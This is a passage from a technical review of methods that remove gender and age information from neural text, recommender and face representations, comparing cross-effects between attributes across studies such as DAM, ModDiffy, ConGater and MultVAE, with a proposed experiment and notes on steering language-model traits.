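On BERT-Base, using the two modules together hid each attribute about as well as its own module did. Hauzenberger and colleagues conclude that merging modules is viable, which is fair for this network. But the cross-effects did not accumulate. In the post-hoc version, the age module alone lowered gender leakage considerably, yet adding it to the gender module did not reduce that leakage further. Task accuracy also fell to 92.3%, from 93.7% with either module alone.

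The results for BERT-Mini, in the paper's appendix, are worse. In the parallel version, the gender module left gender leakage 5.9 points above chance, and adding the age module raised this to 10.7 points. The age module lowers gender leakage when used alone, but here it reversed much of the gender module's effect. Each module is trained without the other, and in a nonlinear network the combined effect of two weight changes need not equal the sum of their separate effects. A user who turns on a second module therefore can't assume that the first still works.

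#### Combinations of gender and age

*Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* reports probes for combinations such as "older woman", which neither Linz paper does. It uses the same task, with age reduced to two groups, and compares FaRM with joint adversarial removal by an earlier method, Adversarial Scrubber. After adversarial removal, probes exceeded the majority-class baseline by 2.2 points for age and 1.6 for gender, but by 9.1 for the four combinations.

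FaRM measures how much space the vectors take up overall and within each group, and trains the network to make the two equal. It reduced the score for combinations to at most 0.7 points above the baseline. This more thorough removal modestly lowered the F-score for mentions, from 88.6 to between 86.4 and 87.0.

### The collapse of INLP

INLP, which repeatedly deletes the directions that a linear classifier uses, did very badly on this task. In the DAM paper's experiments with BERT-Base, task accuracy was 69.4% after removing gender and 49.8%, which is chance, after removing age. The age probe scored 27.6% after removing age, higher than the 25.5% it scored after removing gender. On BERT-Mini, task accuracy was 69.3% after removing gender and 66.7% after removing age.

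Part of this gap may come from a different starting point. Researchers often apply INLP to a pre-trained network that has not been fine-tuned for the task, and Kumar and colleagues do not say whether theirs had been. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* that probes on pre-trained BERT vectors reached an F-score of only 72.3 for mentions. If INLP started from such vectors, removing gender lowered the F-score by about three points, not twenty-three. That starting point would also explain why the gender probe scored almost the same whether INLP removed gender (54.4%) or age (54.6%).

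The fall to chance after removing age needs another explanation. Kumar and colleagues used ten rounds of removal, which would delete about 50 of the 768 dimensions for five age groups. Deleting 50 dimensions at random would do little damage. Either the deleted dimensions happened to contain the information about mentions, or the task classifier failed to train.

The loss of task accuracy from INLP also depends on how one applies it. On BERT's representations of biographies, *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* reports that INLP lowered accuracy at predicting occupation only from 80.9% to 77.8%, but a nonlinear probe could still identify gender 94.9% of the time. In the DAM paper, INLP reduced the gender probe's accuracy on biographies to 50.5%, but occupation accuracy was only 66.3%.

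Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on one attribute at a time because they knew of no principled way to extend it to several, although Subramanian and colleagues had already published such an extension.

### Does a correlation between gender and age explain the results?

The correlation between gender and age among the PAN16 tweets is unknown, but the imbalance imagined earlier, in which men wrote 60% of the tweets by people aged 35 or over and 45% of the rest, gives an idea of how much it could matter. With that imbalance, a probe that identifies each gender correctly 70.4% of the time would attribute 54% of the older group's tweets to men, and 48% of the younger group's. Removal has to close this 6-point gap for the guesses to reveal nothing about age. It could do so by changing 3% of the guesses in each group, which would lower the gender score by about 3 points at most. The gender score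 fell by 18 points when Hauzenberger and colleagues removed age by full fine-tuning.

#### The same labels with different cross-effects

If correlated labels were the main cause, methods that remove the same amount of age information from the same data should have similar effects on gender. The ModDiffy paper tests five ways of removing only age from BERT-Base. All five eliminated about two thirds of the above-chance age leakage, but their effects on gender differed enormously:

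| Removing only age | Age leakage eliminated | Gender leakage eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 66% | 89% |
| ModDiffy, parallel | 70% | 81% |
| One adapter for task and removal | 67% | 52% |
| One sparse module for task and removal | 67% | 44% |
| ModDiffy, post-hoc | 65% | 33% |

The comparison between full fine-tuning and post-hoc ModDiffy is the most informative, because both have the same original model as their baseline. After age was removed, the age probe scored 31.4% with full fine-tuning and 31.7% with ModDiffy, but the gender probe scored 52.3% and 63.7% respectively. Both methods used the same labels, so the correlation between age and gender labels can't explain the difference. Most of the loss of gender information under full fine-tuning was avoidable.

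This comparison is also evidence against a strong version of the shared-features explanation, in which the original network stored gender and age in the same features. If it had, the post-hoc module could not have removed so much age information while leaving two thirds of the gender leakage. The features may still overlap in part, which would help explain why the other third disappeared.

Parallel ModDiffy also uses small modules, but its cross-effects were almost as large as those of full fine-tuning. Limiting the number of changed weights is therefore not enough to make removal selective. The cross-effects may also arise in the underlying network, since training it alongside the modules may already have made it leak less. Probing that network with both modules switched off would show whether it did, but the paper's tables don't include such a test.

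#### When the target makes no difference

Hauzenberger and colleagues repeated their experiments with a removal objective that replaces the adversary with a penalty on the distance between the groups' average vectors after a nonlinear transformation. With full fine-tuning on BERT-Base, the gender probe scored 62.2% when the target was gender, 61.5% when it was age and 61.4% when it was both. The age probe scored 41.9%, 41.2% and 40.8% for the same three targets. Leakage had fallen substantially, but the choice of target hardly affected the scores. Post-hoc ModDiffy and full fine-tuning of BERT-Mini showed the same pattern.

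These results suggest that the method was mostly removing information indiscriminately. A network can reduce this penalty by making all its vectors more alike, which makes every attribute harder to detect. The same pattern would appear if gender and age were almost identical attributes, but they are far less closely related in this dataset. In the parallel version of ModDiffy, removing age even hid gender better (55.0%) than removing gender did (59.3%).

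#### Evidence from another laboratory

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had found something similar two years before the DAM paper appeared. Their method, Adversarial Scrubber, adds a small network after BERT and trains both to make the adversary as uncertain as possible. They used about 150,000 tweets with two age groups, so chance is 50 for both attributes:

| Adversarial Scrubber, F-scores | Mentions | Gender probe | Age probe |
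|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 88.6 | 69.3 | 66.5 |
| Gender only | 88.6 | 64.2 | 60.6 |
| Age only | 88.7 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Both | 88.6 | 54.4 | 53.8 |

Removing age lowered the gender score more than removing gender did, and removing gender lowered the age score more than removing age did. Each removal protected its own target, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues conclude, but it protected the other attribute just as well.

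Neither removal of a single attribute worked well here, although removing gender brought the gender probe down to 48.6 in the same paper's main experiment, which used a larger set of tweets. The cross-effects in the table therefore come from runs that left most of the leakage of the targeted attribute in place, and they may not show what successful removal would do.

The paper also gives some support for shared features. Training BERT to detect mentions raised the gender score from 60.9 to 68.6 and the age score from 57.7 to 59.0, so the network picked up information about the author while learning the task. One shared feature could be conversational style, since Argamon and colleagues found that words about conversation were more common among women and younger bloggers. But removing both attributes did not reduce performance on mentions, so the task can't have depended much on the features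 that were removed.

#### An easy task hides the damage

The network needs only one number to classify tweets by whether they contain a mention, the estimated probability of a mention. It could discard everything else in the 768-dimensional vector, including information about age, and still reach 93% accuracy. Full fine-tuning restricts the network least in doing this, and it also had the largest cross-effect on gender.

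Stable task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that removal was selective. If a task required the vector to keep more information, the same unselective removal would either lower performance or be impossible. Consistent with this, cross-effects have been weaker in recommender systems, which have to keep more information about each user.

Unselective removal is the best explanation for the largest cross-effects in these papers, but no one has tested it directly. A network that recognises individual authors could produce similar results, because features that identify a person also reveal their gender and age.

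### An experiment that could decide

A useful test could follow Elazar and Goldberg, who supplemented their balanced data with training sets in which one group wrote 80% of the tweets with one task label and 20% of those with the other. They trained and tested the probes on balanced data, so that a probe could not score well just by predicting the task label. On the mention task, the imbalance raised gender leakage from 60.1% to 64.0%, while age leakage barely changed.

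One could vary the correlation between gender and age in the same way. In one training set, men would write half the tweets for each combination of age group and task label. In the other, men would write 80% of the older group's tweets and 20% of the younger group's. The experimenter would remove gender from networks trained on each set, then probe the networks for age using balanced tweets. If correlated labels cause the cross-effect, it should disappear in networks trained on the first set. The Linz studies didn't balance the sensitive attributes in PAN16. They did balance them within each task label for their other two datasets, but doing the same in PAN16 would not have made gender independent of age.

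Balancing the labels can't separate the remaining explanations, so the experiment also needs a placebo. The experimenter would give each author a random label, equally common in every combination of gender and age, and train the network to hide it. This label has nothing to do with gender or age, but an adversary can still learn it by recognising authors. It would also help to probe for a property unrelated to the author, such as the length of the tweet, before and after removing gender. The explanations make different predictions:

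| Cause of the cross-effect | Removing gender from balanced data | Removing the random label | Predicting tweet length after removing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated labels | Age leakage unchanged | Age leakage unchanged | As easy as before |
| Shared language features | Age leakage falls | Age leakage unchanged | As easy as before |
| Recognition of authors | Age leakage falls, but only for authors in the probe's training data | Age leakage falls for the same authors | As easy as before |
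| Unselective removal | Age leakage falls | Age leakage falls | Harder |

If several causes operate together, the sizes of these changes would indicate how much each contributes. The experiment should use two age groups, since only six of the authors are 65 or over. It should also compare methods at equal leakage of the target attribute, because otherwise a method could appear more selective only because it removed less.

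## Controls that can be turned up and down after training

DAM and ModDiffy let a user switch the removal of an attribute on or off, but not choose a strength in between. Developers could train a separate model for each combination of strengths, but five strengths each for gender and age would take 25 models. Masoudian and colleagues developed ConGater (Controllable Gate Adapter) so that a single trained network covers the whole range. They also tested a version with one control for gender and one for age, and found that each control changes the leakage of both attributes.

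### How ConGater's gates work

ConGater adds a small network after each of BERT's blocks. This network takes the block's output vector and computes a number x for every coordinate. A formula then converts x into a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = 1 − log₂(w + 1) / (1 + eˣ)

ConGater multiplies each coordinate by its gate and passes the result to the next block. The user chooses the setting w, between 0 and 1, which limits how far the gates can close:

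| Setting w | Gate at x = −2 | Gate at x = 0 | Gate at x = 2 | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |

At w = 0, all gates are fully open, so the network behaves as if ConGater were absent. At w = 1, the formula is the ordinary sigmoid function, which can close a gate almost completely.

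If c = log₂(w + 1), the gate equals (1 − c) plus c times its full-strength value. Within one layer, raising w therefore moves the vector in a straight line from its original position to its fully filtered one, and w = 0.5 moves it 58% of the way. Over several layers the path is no longer straight, because each gate network receives a vector that earlier gates have already changed.

Training uses only the two ends of the scale. In the tweet experiments, the researchers alternated between two steps. With w = 0, they trained BERT on the mention task. With w = 1, they froze BERT and trained the gates on the task and against an adversary for the attribute. This keeps the compute needed for training low, but it does not directly optimise the settings between 0 and 1.

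### Results for one attribute

At full strength, ConGater hid age almost completely on BERT-Base and hid gender fairly well, with no loss of accuracy on the mention task:

| BERT-Base | Task accuracy | Gender probe | Age probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 93.6% | 69.6% | 42.3% |
| Adversarial removal, full fine-tuning | 92.4% | 59.8% | 31.3% |
| Adversarial removal, ordinary adapter | 92.1–92.2% | 54.2% | 21.7% |
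| ConGater, w = 1 | 93.8% | 55.3% | 21.3% |

Each attribute's probe score comes from a model that targeted only that attribute. The paper doesn't report how removing gender with a single gate affected age, or the reverse.

Masoudian and colleagues write that, on every dataset and model, ConGater left less information about the attribute than full fine-tuning did. Their table shows an exception on RoBERTa, another text encoder, where the gender probe scored 55.4% with ConGater and 52.0% after adversarial fine-tuning. On BERT-Mini, ordinary adapters hid gender better than ConGater (53.1% compared with 56.4%) but scored only 81.3% on the task, compared with 90.2% for ConGater.

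The researchers also trained new probes at intermediate settings and found that leakage fell continuously as w rose. A new probe can undo the partial shrinkage of a linear eraser, but ConGater changes the vectors in every layer, and the nonlinear processing between layers makes these changes harder to undo. The probes also had limited training.

#### The cost of the last step

ConGater's search experiment shows most clearly how task performance changes with the setting. The researchers trained a ranking model to return passages without a slant towards either gender, and compared it with models they retrained for each penalty on gendered results. The ranking score is higher when a relevant passage appears nearer the top, and the neutrality score is higher when the top ten passages are less gendered.

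| Search model | Ranking score | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| ConGater, w = 0 | 0.234 | 0.903 |
| ConGater, w = 0.4 | 0.227 | 0.917 |
| ConGater, w = 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.942 |
| ConGater, w = 1 | 0.168 | 0.970 |
| Retrained with a moderate penalty | 0.183 | 0.943 |
| Retrained with a strong penalty | 0.079 | 0.972 |

ConGater ranked passages better than the retrained models at similar neutrality. Each gain in neutrality lowers ranking quality more towards the end of the scale, although Masoudian and colleagues describe ConGater's control of the trade-off as linear. Going from 0 to 0.8 produces 58% of the total gain in neutrality and 39% of the total loss in ranking quality. Going from 0.8 to 1 produces the remaining 42% of the gain and 61% of the loss.

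#### Changes in individual predictions

Average accuracy can stay stable even when many individual predictions change. Without removal, the network classified one female physician as a nurse from her biography, and this prediction changed as the researchers raised the gender setting. Another female physician was classified correctly at first but as a nurse at higher settings. The gender and age controls can also affect the same input differently, even if both leave average accuracy unchanged. In the tweet data, raising the gender setting made the network misclassify one man's tweet that mentioned another user. Raising the age setting also lowered the network's confidence in the correct answer, but the answer stayed correct even at full strength.

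### Two controls in one network

The two-attribute version of ConGater has one set of gates for gender and another for age, each with its own setting. In every layer, it multiplies each coordinate by both of its gates. If both gate networks output x = 0 for a coordinate, and the age setting is 1 and the gender setting is 0.1, the coordinate shrinks to 0.5 × 0.93 = 0.47 of its original value. If a coordinate carries information about both attributes, turning up either setting weakens both signals.

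Within a layer, the order of the two gates does not matter, unlike the order of two projections. The gender gate also shrinks a given coordinate by the same percentage whatever the age setting. This independence ends at the next layer, where both gate networks receive the changed vector and may produce different gates.

Masoudian and colleagues tested this version on the PAN16 tweets with BERT-Mini. Task accuracy held up across the settings, and leakage generally fell as the settings rose. Changing one setting also changed the probe's score for the other attribute. The researchers take this as a sign that gender and age are probably correlated, but overlapping gates would have the same effect even if the labels were independent.

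The paper gives age 1 with gender 0.1 as an example of a combination at which the leakage of both attributes is lowest. At a gender setting of 0.1, every gender gate stays at 0.86 or above, so the gender control is nearly off. The age control must have hidden most of the gender information. This fits the results for DAM on the same small model, where removing only age also made gender harder to detect.

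The evidence for this interaction is thin, coming from one dataset and one small model. The paper presents the results as heat maps, with no measure of how much they varied between training runs. Neighbouring combinations may differ only by chance, so repeating the experiment might give a different best setting. The researchers call the results preliminary.

#### Why a higher setting can increase leakage

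The method does not guarantee that leakage is lowest when both controls are at full strength. Suppose G is +1 for men and −1 for women, and a layer has two coordinates, A = G and B = 2G. The next layer keeps only the difference A − B, plus some noise. Suppose also that the gender gate at full strength halves B and leaves A alone, which makes the difference zero and hides gender. If B also carries information about age, the age gate may have learned to halve it too. Either gate alone then hides gender, but together they reduce B to a quarter of its value, so the difference becomes G − 0.5G = 0.5G and gender leaks again.

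| Gender setting | Size of gender signal, age at 0 | Size of gender signal, age at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

When the age control is off, raising the gender control makes gender harder to detect, as intended, but when the age control is at full strength, raising the gender control makes gender easier to detect.

ConGater runs the text through the network again at each setting, and what one layer shrinks affects what the next layers compute. The final vector at age 1 and gender 1 is therefore not a function of the vector at age 1 and gender 0.1, and either can contain more information about gender than the other. The data-processing inequality would rule out an increase at the higher setting only if the network produced that vector by filtering the one for the lower setting.

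Training both gates together at full strength would discourage this kind of overcorrection when both settings are 1, but other combinations could still behave unexpectedly. Training at randomly chosen pairs of settings might help, though it would require more training. Nobody has tested whether overcorrection explains the ConGater result.

### Mixing vectors from separate removals

Two later methods for recommender systems remove each attribute separately and then mix the results. Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, let the network choose the removal strengths for each user. If P₁h is the vector h after removing gender and P₂h is h after removing age, the mixture for two attributes is

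h − a₁(h − P₁h) − a₂(h − P₂h)

The weights a₁ and a₂ must add up to 1, so removing gender more strongly means removing age more weakly, and the formula can't remove both at full strength. With three attributes in perpendicular directions and equal weights, each signal would keep two thirds of its length, and a newly trained probe could compensate for the reduction.

Cui and colleagues nevertheless report very low leakage after removing gender, age and occupation from a film recommender. On average, the probes' AUROC was 0.002 from chance, compared with 0.178 before removal. The weighted sum alone can't explain this, but the method applies it in every layer and also fine-tunes the network, which may account for the rest.

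The recommender ranked the right film first 58.0% of the time without removal, 56.1% after removing all three attributes, and only 38% to 40% after removing a single attribute. The single-attribute runs apparently lacked the adapter that restores task performance, so their lower scores don't show that removing more attributes harms performance less. The joint result is also an average over attributes, so it doesn't measure how the removal strength for one attribute affects the leakage of another.

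Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LEGO*, compute one version of each user's embedding for each attribute, with that attribute removed. They then search for the weighted average of these versions that reveals the least about all the attributes. If a user later asks to hide another attribute, the system needs only one new version and new weights.

Averaging an embedding that has gender removed with one that has age removed can restore both attributes. Suppose an embedding consists of one number for gender and one for age. Removing gender gives (0, age), and removing age gives (gender, 0). Their average is (gender/2, age/2), from which a new probe can detect both attributes. In this example, averaging would work only if removing age had also removed gender, so the method would benefit from cross-effects.

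Yu and colleagues prove a limit on how much more their mixture can leak than embeddings optimised for all attributes at once. But the theorem's assumptions imply an even tighter limit for the original embeddings, which have had nothing removed. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the mixture hides anything, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

Those experiments are more encouraging. On two film datasets, LEGO lowered the probes' average balanced accuracy by about 28% when it targeted gender alone and by 24% when it targeted gender, age and occupation. A method that removes the attributes one after another lowered it by about 25% and 14%, respectively. Yu and colleagues warn that sequential removal can reintroduce attributes removed earlier, which could explain the difference. Because the scores are averages, they don't show which attribute became detectable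 again. They also aren't adjusted for chance performance, which is much lower for occupation than for gender.

### Steering with several strengths

Researchers who control the behaviour of language models face a similar problem. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it generates text, for example to make the output warmer or less toxic. The user can choose a strength for each trait, but the vectors for different traits may overlap, so adjusting one trait may also change another.

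Ordinary steering does not hide an attribute. It adds the same vector to every input, so the men's and women's averages stay equally far apart in that layer, and a new probe there can detect gender as well as before. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) instead changes each input in proportion to its own component along the bias direction:

h′ = h + λ · (component of h along the bias direction)

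Setting λ to −1 deletes the component, and setting it to −0.5 halves it. This is the same operation as partial removal in the 30-degree example, with −λ as the removal strength.

Adding several steering vectors causes problems if they are not perpendicular. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, which partly cancel each other, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone, which reinforce each other. Longer vectors can also dominate the sum, so equal settings may not have equal effects. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) addresses the overlap during training by encouraging the vectors to be perpendicular and activating only a few of them for each word or part of a word.

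#### Measuring the interaction

The most detailed measurements come from Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat, a language model, on pairs of traits such as seeking power and seeking wealth. The model answered two-option questions, and its score for a trait was its preference for the option expressing it. To measure interference, they held one trait's steering strength fixed, varied the other's, and calculated the standard deviation of the first trait's score. They then averaged this standard deviation over the first trait's steering strengths.

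They compared ordinary steering with a method that sets the amount of each trait instead of adding to it. The method describes the relevant part of each internal vector as a combination of the two trait vectors and sets both coefficients at once. These are the results for wealth-seeking:

| Other trait | Cosine between the vectors | Interference, adding | Interference, setting both |
|---|---|---|---|
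| Seeking power | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Accepting correction | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Interference falls surprisingly little as the vectors become closer to perpendicular. With ordinary steering, the almost perpendicular pair still has about three quarters of the interference of the most similar pair. So the overlap between the vectors in one layer can't be the main source of interference here. The later layers may combine the two changes, as they can in ConGater.

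One can also set the traits one after the other, but setting the second partly undoes the first. Across the strongly related pairs, interference averaged 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set last. When Ogasawara and colleagues set both at once, it averaged 0.83 for each trait. The joint method makes the order irrelevant, but the sequential method has less interference on average (0.67).

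Part of the remaining interference may come from how the joint method defines its controls. Changing the power coefficient moves the internal vector along the power direction. In this model, that direction has a cosine of 0.87 with the coordination direction, so the change also moves the vector along the coordination direction. If later layers respond to that movement, the two controls will still interact.

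In a test with warmth and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the facts, reducing only sycophancy lowered its score from 85.0 to 46.0 but also lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding the warmth vector raised warmth only to 30.0, while the joint method raised it to 43.0. Sycophancy was 51.5 in both cases. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that some of their training examples expressed both traits. Few examples were warm without being sycophantic, so the data may not have defined that combination well.

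#### Unreliable controls for a single attribute

Even with only one control, increasing the strength does not always increase the effect. In the same study, the score for seeking power peaked at about half the usual steering strength and then declined. The researchers therefore searched for the range in which each control worked steadily and rescaled that range to run from −1 to 1. *DSO* (2025), which reduces occupational bias in models that process images and text, also has an adjustable strength, from 0 to 1. It reports that changing the strength of the alternatives it tested had unpredictable effects on bias.

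*GAPS* (2026) is the closest of these methods to ConGater because it turns steering on or off separately for each coordinate. In two language models, it reduced toxicity while harming text quality no more than methods that turn steering on or off only for each token. The experiments tested only toxicity, so they provide no evidence about how attributes interact.

*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), which evaluates control over pairs of traits in generated text, notes that systematic tests with several attributes are still limited. The interference measure used for steering would also work for ConGater. An experimenter could hold the gender setting fixed, vary the age setting, and calculate the standard deviation of the gender probe's score. Repeating this over several training runs would show how much of the variation comes from interaction between the controls and how much from chance.

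## The same question in recommenders, faces and other data

Removing gender from tweet representations often hid most of the information about age too. In a film recommender with the same kind of adversaries, removing either attribute left the other almost as easy to predict as before. But a different team, using data from the same film viewers, found that removing either attribute greatly changed how easy the other was to predict. How a network trains therefore seems to matter more than which people are in the data, and experiments on faces and voices also suggest this.

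### A film recommender with two adversaries

Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, removed gender and age from MultVAE, a recommender that learns by compressing and rebuilding users' histories. Its encoder takes a list recording whether the user watched each of 3,416 films. For each coordinate of the user's vector, the encoder computes the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the network draws a value at random from it. The decoder must then reconstruct the whole history from the vector. The model recommends films that the decoder scores highly but that are missing from the history.

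Two adversaries take the same vector as input. One predicts gender as a class, the other predicts age as a number, and each sends a reversed gradient back to the encoder. The researchers set each removal strength to 0, 1, 200, 400, 600 or 800, which gives 36 combinations: one without removal, five that remove only gender, five that remove only age and 25 that remove both. Large strengths are needed because the reconstruction loss is much larger than the adversaries' losses, presumably because it is summed over thousands of films.

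The data came from MovieLens-1M, a public collection of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people, 72% of them men. After training, the researchers froze the network and trained new probes on the encoder's means rather than on random samples. They split the data by user, so they tested the probes only on people whose data had not been used to train them.

The gender probe's score is again balanced accuracy. The age probe's score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and true ages, so a higher error means less leakage. Escobedo and colleagues divide ages by 60 years and report percentages, so an error of 14.5 corresponds to 8.7 years. If ages followed a normal distribution with this dataset's standard deviation of 12.9 years, always guessing the average age would give a mean error of 10.3 years, or 17.2 on the paper's scale. A probe with an error of about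 17 therefore recovers almost no information about age. The ranking score, NDCG, is higher when films the user watched appear nearer the top of the ten recommendations.

| Removal | Gender probe | Age error | Age error in years | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 14.5 | 8.7 | 62.7 |
| Gender only | 59.1% | 14.5 | 8.7 | 61.2 |
| Age only | 69.3% | 17.1 | 10.3 | 62.5 |
| Both, best setting for gender | 57.1% | 16.9 | 10.1 | 61.2 |
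| Both, best setting for age | 59.0% | 17.1 | 10.3 | 61.1 |

Removing only age eliminated 2% of the above-chance gender leakage, and removing only gender raised the age error about 3% as much as removing age did. For tweets, with full fine-tuning of BERT-Base, these figures were 89% and 56%.

Age-only removal left gender as easy to detect as before. Weak removal can't explain this, because the method hid age nearly completely, bringing the error in predicting it to about the level of a constant guess. The evidence is weaker in the other direction, because gender-only removal reduced gender detection only to 59.1%, and more complete removal might have affected age more.

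The researchers repeated the experiment with the listening histories of 8,663 users of the music site Last.fm. Removing only gender lowered the gender probe's score from 67.0% to 53.0%. When only age was removed, the score was 68.0%. The age error was 5.1 years without removal and at most 5.3 years in any version. Since even an adversary for age hardly changed this error, the results on this data don't establish whether removing gender affects age.

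### How the two strengths interact

Escobedo and colleagues also plot all 36 combinations for the film data. The age error rises markedly once the age strength reaches 200 and levels off at about 400. The gender strength hardly affects the age error.

Gender leakage drops sharply when the gender strength reaches 200, is lowest with both strengths at 400, and rises again when the gender strength is 600 or more. The researchers suspect that very strong reversed gradients steer the encoder's training towards the adversaries' objectives. Removing age alone does not hide gender, but combining the gender adversary with an age strength of 200 or 600 makes gender harder to detect than using the gender adversary alone.

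Ranking quality generally falls as the strength of either the gender or the age adversary rises, and for a given gender strength it is highest with the age adversary off. A strength of 1 has almost no effect. With the gender strength at 1, gender was slightly easier to detect than in the original model.

The apparent advantage of joint removal over gender-only removal in hiding gender, 57.1% compared with 59.1%, may be luck. The joint result is the best of 25 settings, while the gender-only result is the best of five. The standard deviation across the five parts of the data was about 5.6 points, so each average has a standard error of about 2.5. If all the settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 25 would beat the best of five by about 2 points on average. The settings share the same data, so their errors are not fully independent and the effect is probably smaller,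 but luck could still account for much of the difference.

### Choosing a setting

A developer with such a grid has to balance gender leakage, age leakage and ranking quality. Combining them into one score would require choosing a weight for each, and a good ranking could then offset unacceptable leakage. It is safer to discard the settings that would be poor choices under any weighting and then apply explicit limits.

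A setting can be ruled out if another is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. In the table, the joint setting that is best for gender beats gender-only removal on gender leakage, on age error and, very narrowly, on NDCG (61.21 compared with 61.15). This rules out gender-only removal, even for a developer who cares only about gender. The other four settings remain, because each beats every other on at least one measure.

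The next step is to state how much leakage is acceptable and pick the best ranking among the settings that comply:

| Limits | Settings that comply | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Age error of at least 10 years | Age only, both joint settings | Age only, NDCG 62.5 |
| The same, and gender probe at most 60% | Both joint settings | Best joint setting for gender, NDCG 61.2 |
| The same, and gender probe at most 55% | None | Relax a limit or use another method |

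In the plots, raising the gender strength from 400 to 800 increases gender leakage, worsens the ranking and hardly affects age. This suggests that, with the full grid, most settings at the top of the scale would be ruled out. A developer who chose the maximum strength, expecting it to give the most protection, would get one of the worst combinations.

The two joint settings differ by 1.9 points of balanced accuracy, a tenth of a year on age and 0.16 points of NDCG. These differences are small enough to be noise, so the settings are best treated as tied. The main reason to rule out the gender-only setting is age, where the difference of 1.4 years is clearly larger than the noise. Because the best of 36 results will usually look worse when measured again, the developer should choose the setting on one group of users and remeasure its leakage on another, with newly trained probes.

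A setting chosen for one implementation may not suit another. Yu and colleagues ran the same adversarial method on MultVAE with the same film data, and recommendation quality fell much further. NDCG dropped by 46% when they removed gender and by 52% when they removed gender and age, compared with 2% in the original study. Their scores are on a different level (4.40 before removal), so only the relative losses are comparable. With NCF, another neural recommender, the same method did not reduce recommendation quality. With a graph-based recommender on a smaller film dataset, the gender probe's score after removal had a standard deviation of 18 points over ten runs.

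Such instability is still a problem. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) say in *FedAU2* that adversarial training is the most feasible way to remove attributes in recommenders that keep each person's data on their own device. But they name unstable training, caused by differences between users' data, as one of its two main difficulties. To reduce the instability, they adjust the adversarial training to each user's data.

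### Large cross-effects in the same film data

Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, had already removed gender, age and occupation from representations of the MovieLens-1M users. They treated users and films as points in a network and ratings as links between them. Each user has a vector of 30 numbers, which the model uses to predict how the user would rate a film.

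Their method trains one filter for each attribute, a small network that alters the user's vector. If a user asks to hide gender and age, the system averages the two filters' outputs. Averaging vectors from separate removals can restore both attributes, but here the adversaries receive the average during training, so the filters are trained to work in combination. Each training step uses a random set of attributes to hide.

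Bose and Hamilton also trained separate models that each removed a single attribute. The scores are AUROC for gender and the share of users placed in the correct class for age and occupation. The last row gives the result of always guessing the largest class.

| Removed | Gender probe | Age probe | Occupation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.712 | 0.412 | 0.146 |
| Gender | 0.532 | 0.341 | 0.141 |
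| Age | 0.541 | 0.333 | 0.108 |
| Occupation | 0.551 | 0.321 | 0.131 |
| All three, with filters | 0.511 | 0.313 | 0.121 |
| Guessing | 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.126 |

Removing only age eliminated 81% of the above-chance gender leakage, nearly as much as removing gender did (85%). Removing any one of the three attributes (gender, age or occupation) lowered the age probe's score below that of guessing. The occupation adversary hid age better than the age adversary did, and the age adversary hid occupation better than the occupation adversary.

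Bose and Hamilton interpret these results as a sign that the attributes are correlated in the dataset. Escobedo and colleagues, however, found almost no cross-effect and suggest that gender and age depend little on each other. Both studies use the same 6,040 people with the same labels, so the labels can't explain why their results differ.

The loss of accuracy on the task is a better clue. With the filters for all three attributes, the typical error of a predicted rating rose 17%, from 0.865 to 1.01 stars, while the film histories lost only 2% of their ranking quality. A model can predict ratings fairly well by ignoring the user and giving everyone the film's average rating. If the error of that method is close to 1.01, the filtered vectors contain very little about anyone's taste, and it would be unsurprising that they reveal little about age or gender. Bose and Hamilton don't report this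 comparison.

The combinable filters worked well on new combinations of attributes. In data from Reddit, the attributes to hide were whether a user had commented in each of ten communities. The researchers withheld 10% of the possible combinations from training, and the filters hid the attributes only slightly less well on those, by 0.025 in the probes' average AUROC. On this dataset, however, the filters hid the attributes less well than separately trained models did.

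### Face templates

A face recognition system stores a vector for each person, called a template, and compares it with the vector from a new photograph. In *Suppressing Gender and Age in Face Templates Using Incremental Variable Elimination* (2019), Terhörst and colleagues train an ensemble of decision trees to predict an attribute from the template, delete the coordinates the trees rely on most, and repeat the process on the rest. They report that this often suppressed gender and age to a high degree with a negligible loss in recognition.

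Later tests were less favourable. *Multi-IVE* (Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to remove sex, age and ethnicity together. On templates from ArcFace, a widely used recognition network, deleting the most revealing coordinates worked no better than deleting coordinates at random. After 400 of the 512 coordinates were deleted, probes still identified sex with 85% accuracy and age group, out of three, with 60%. The information is apparently spread across nearly all the coordinates, so deleting a small set would not remove it.

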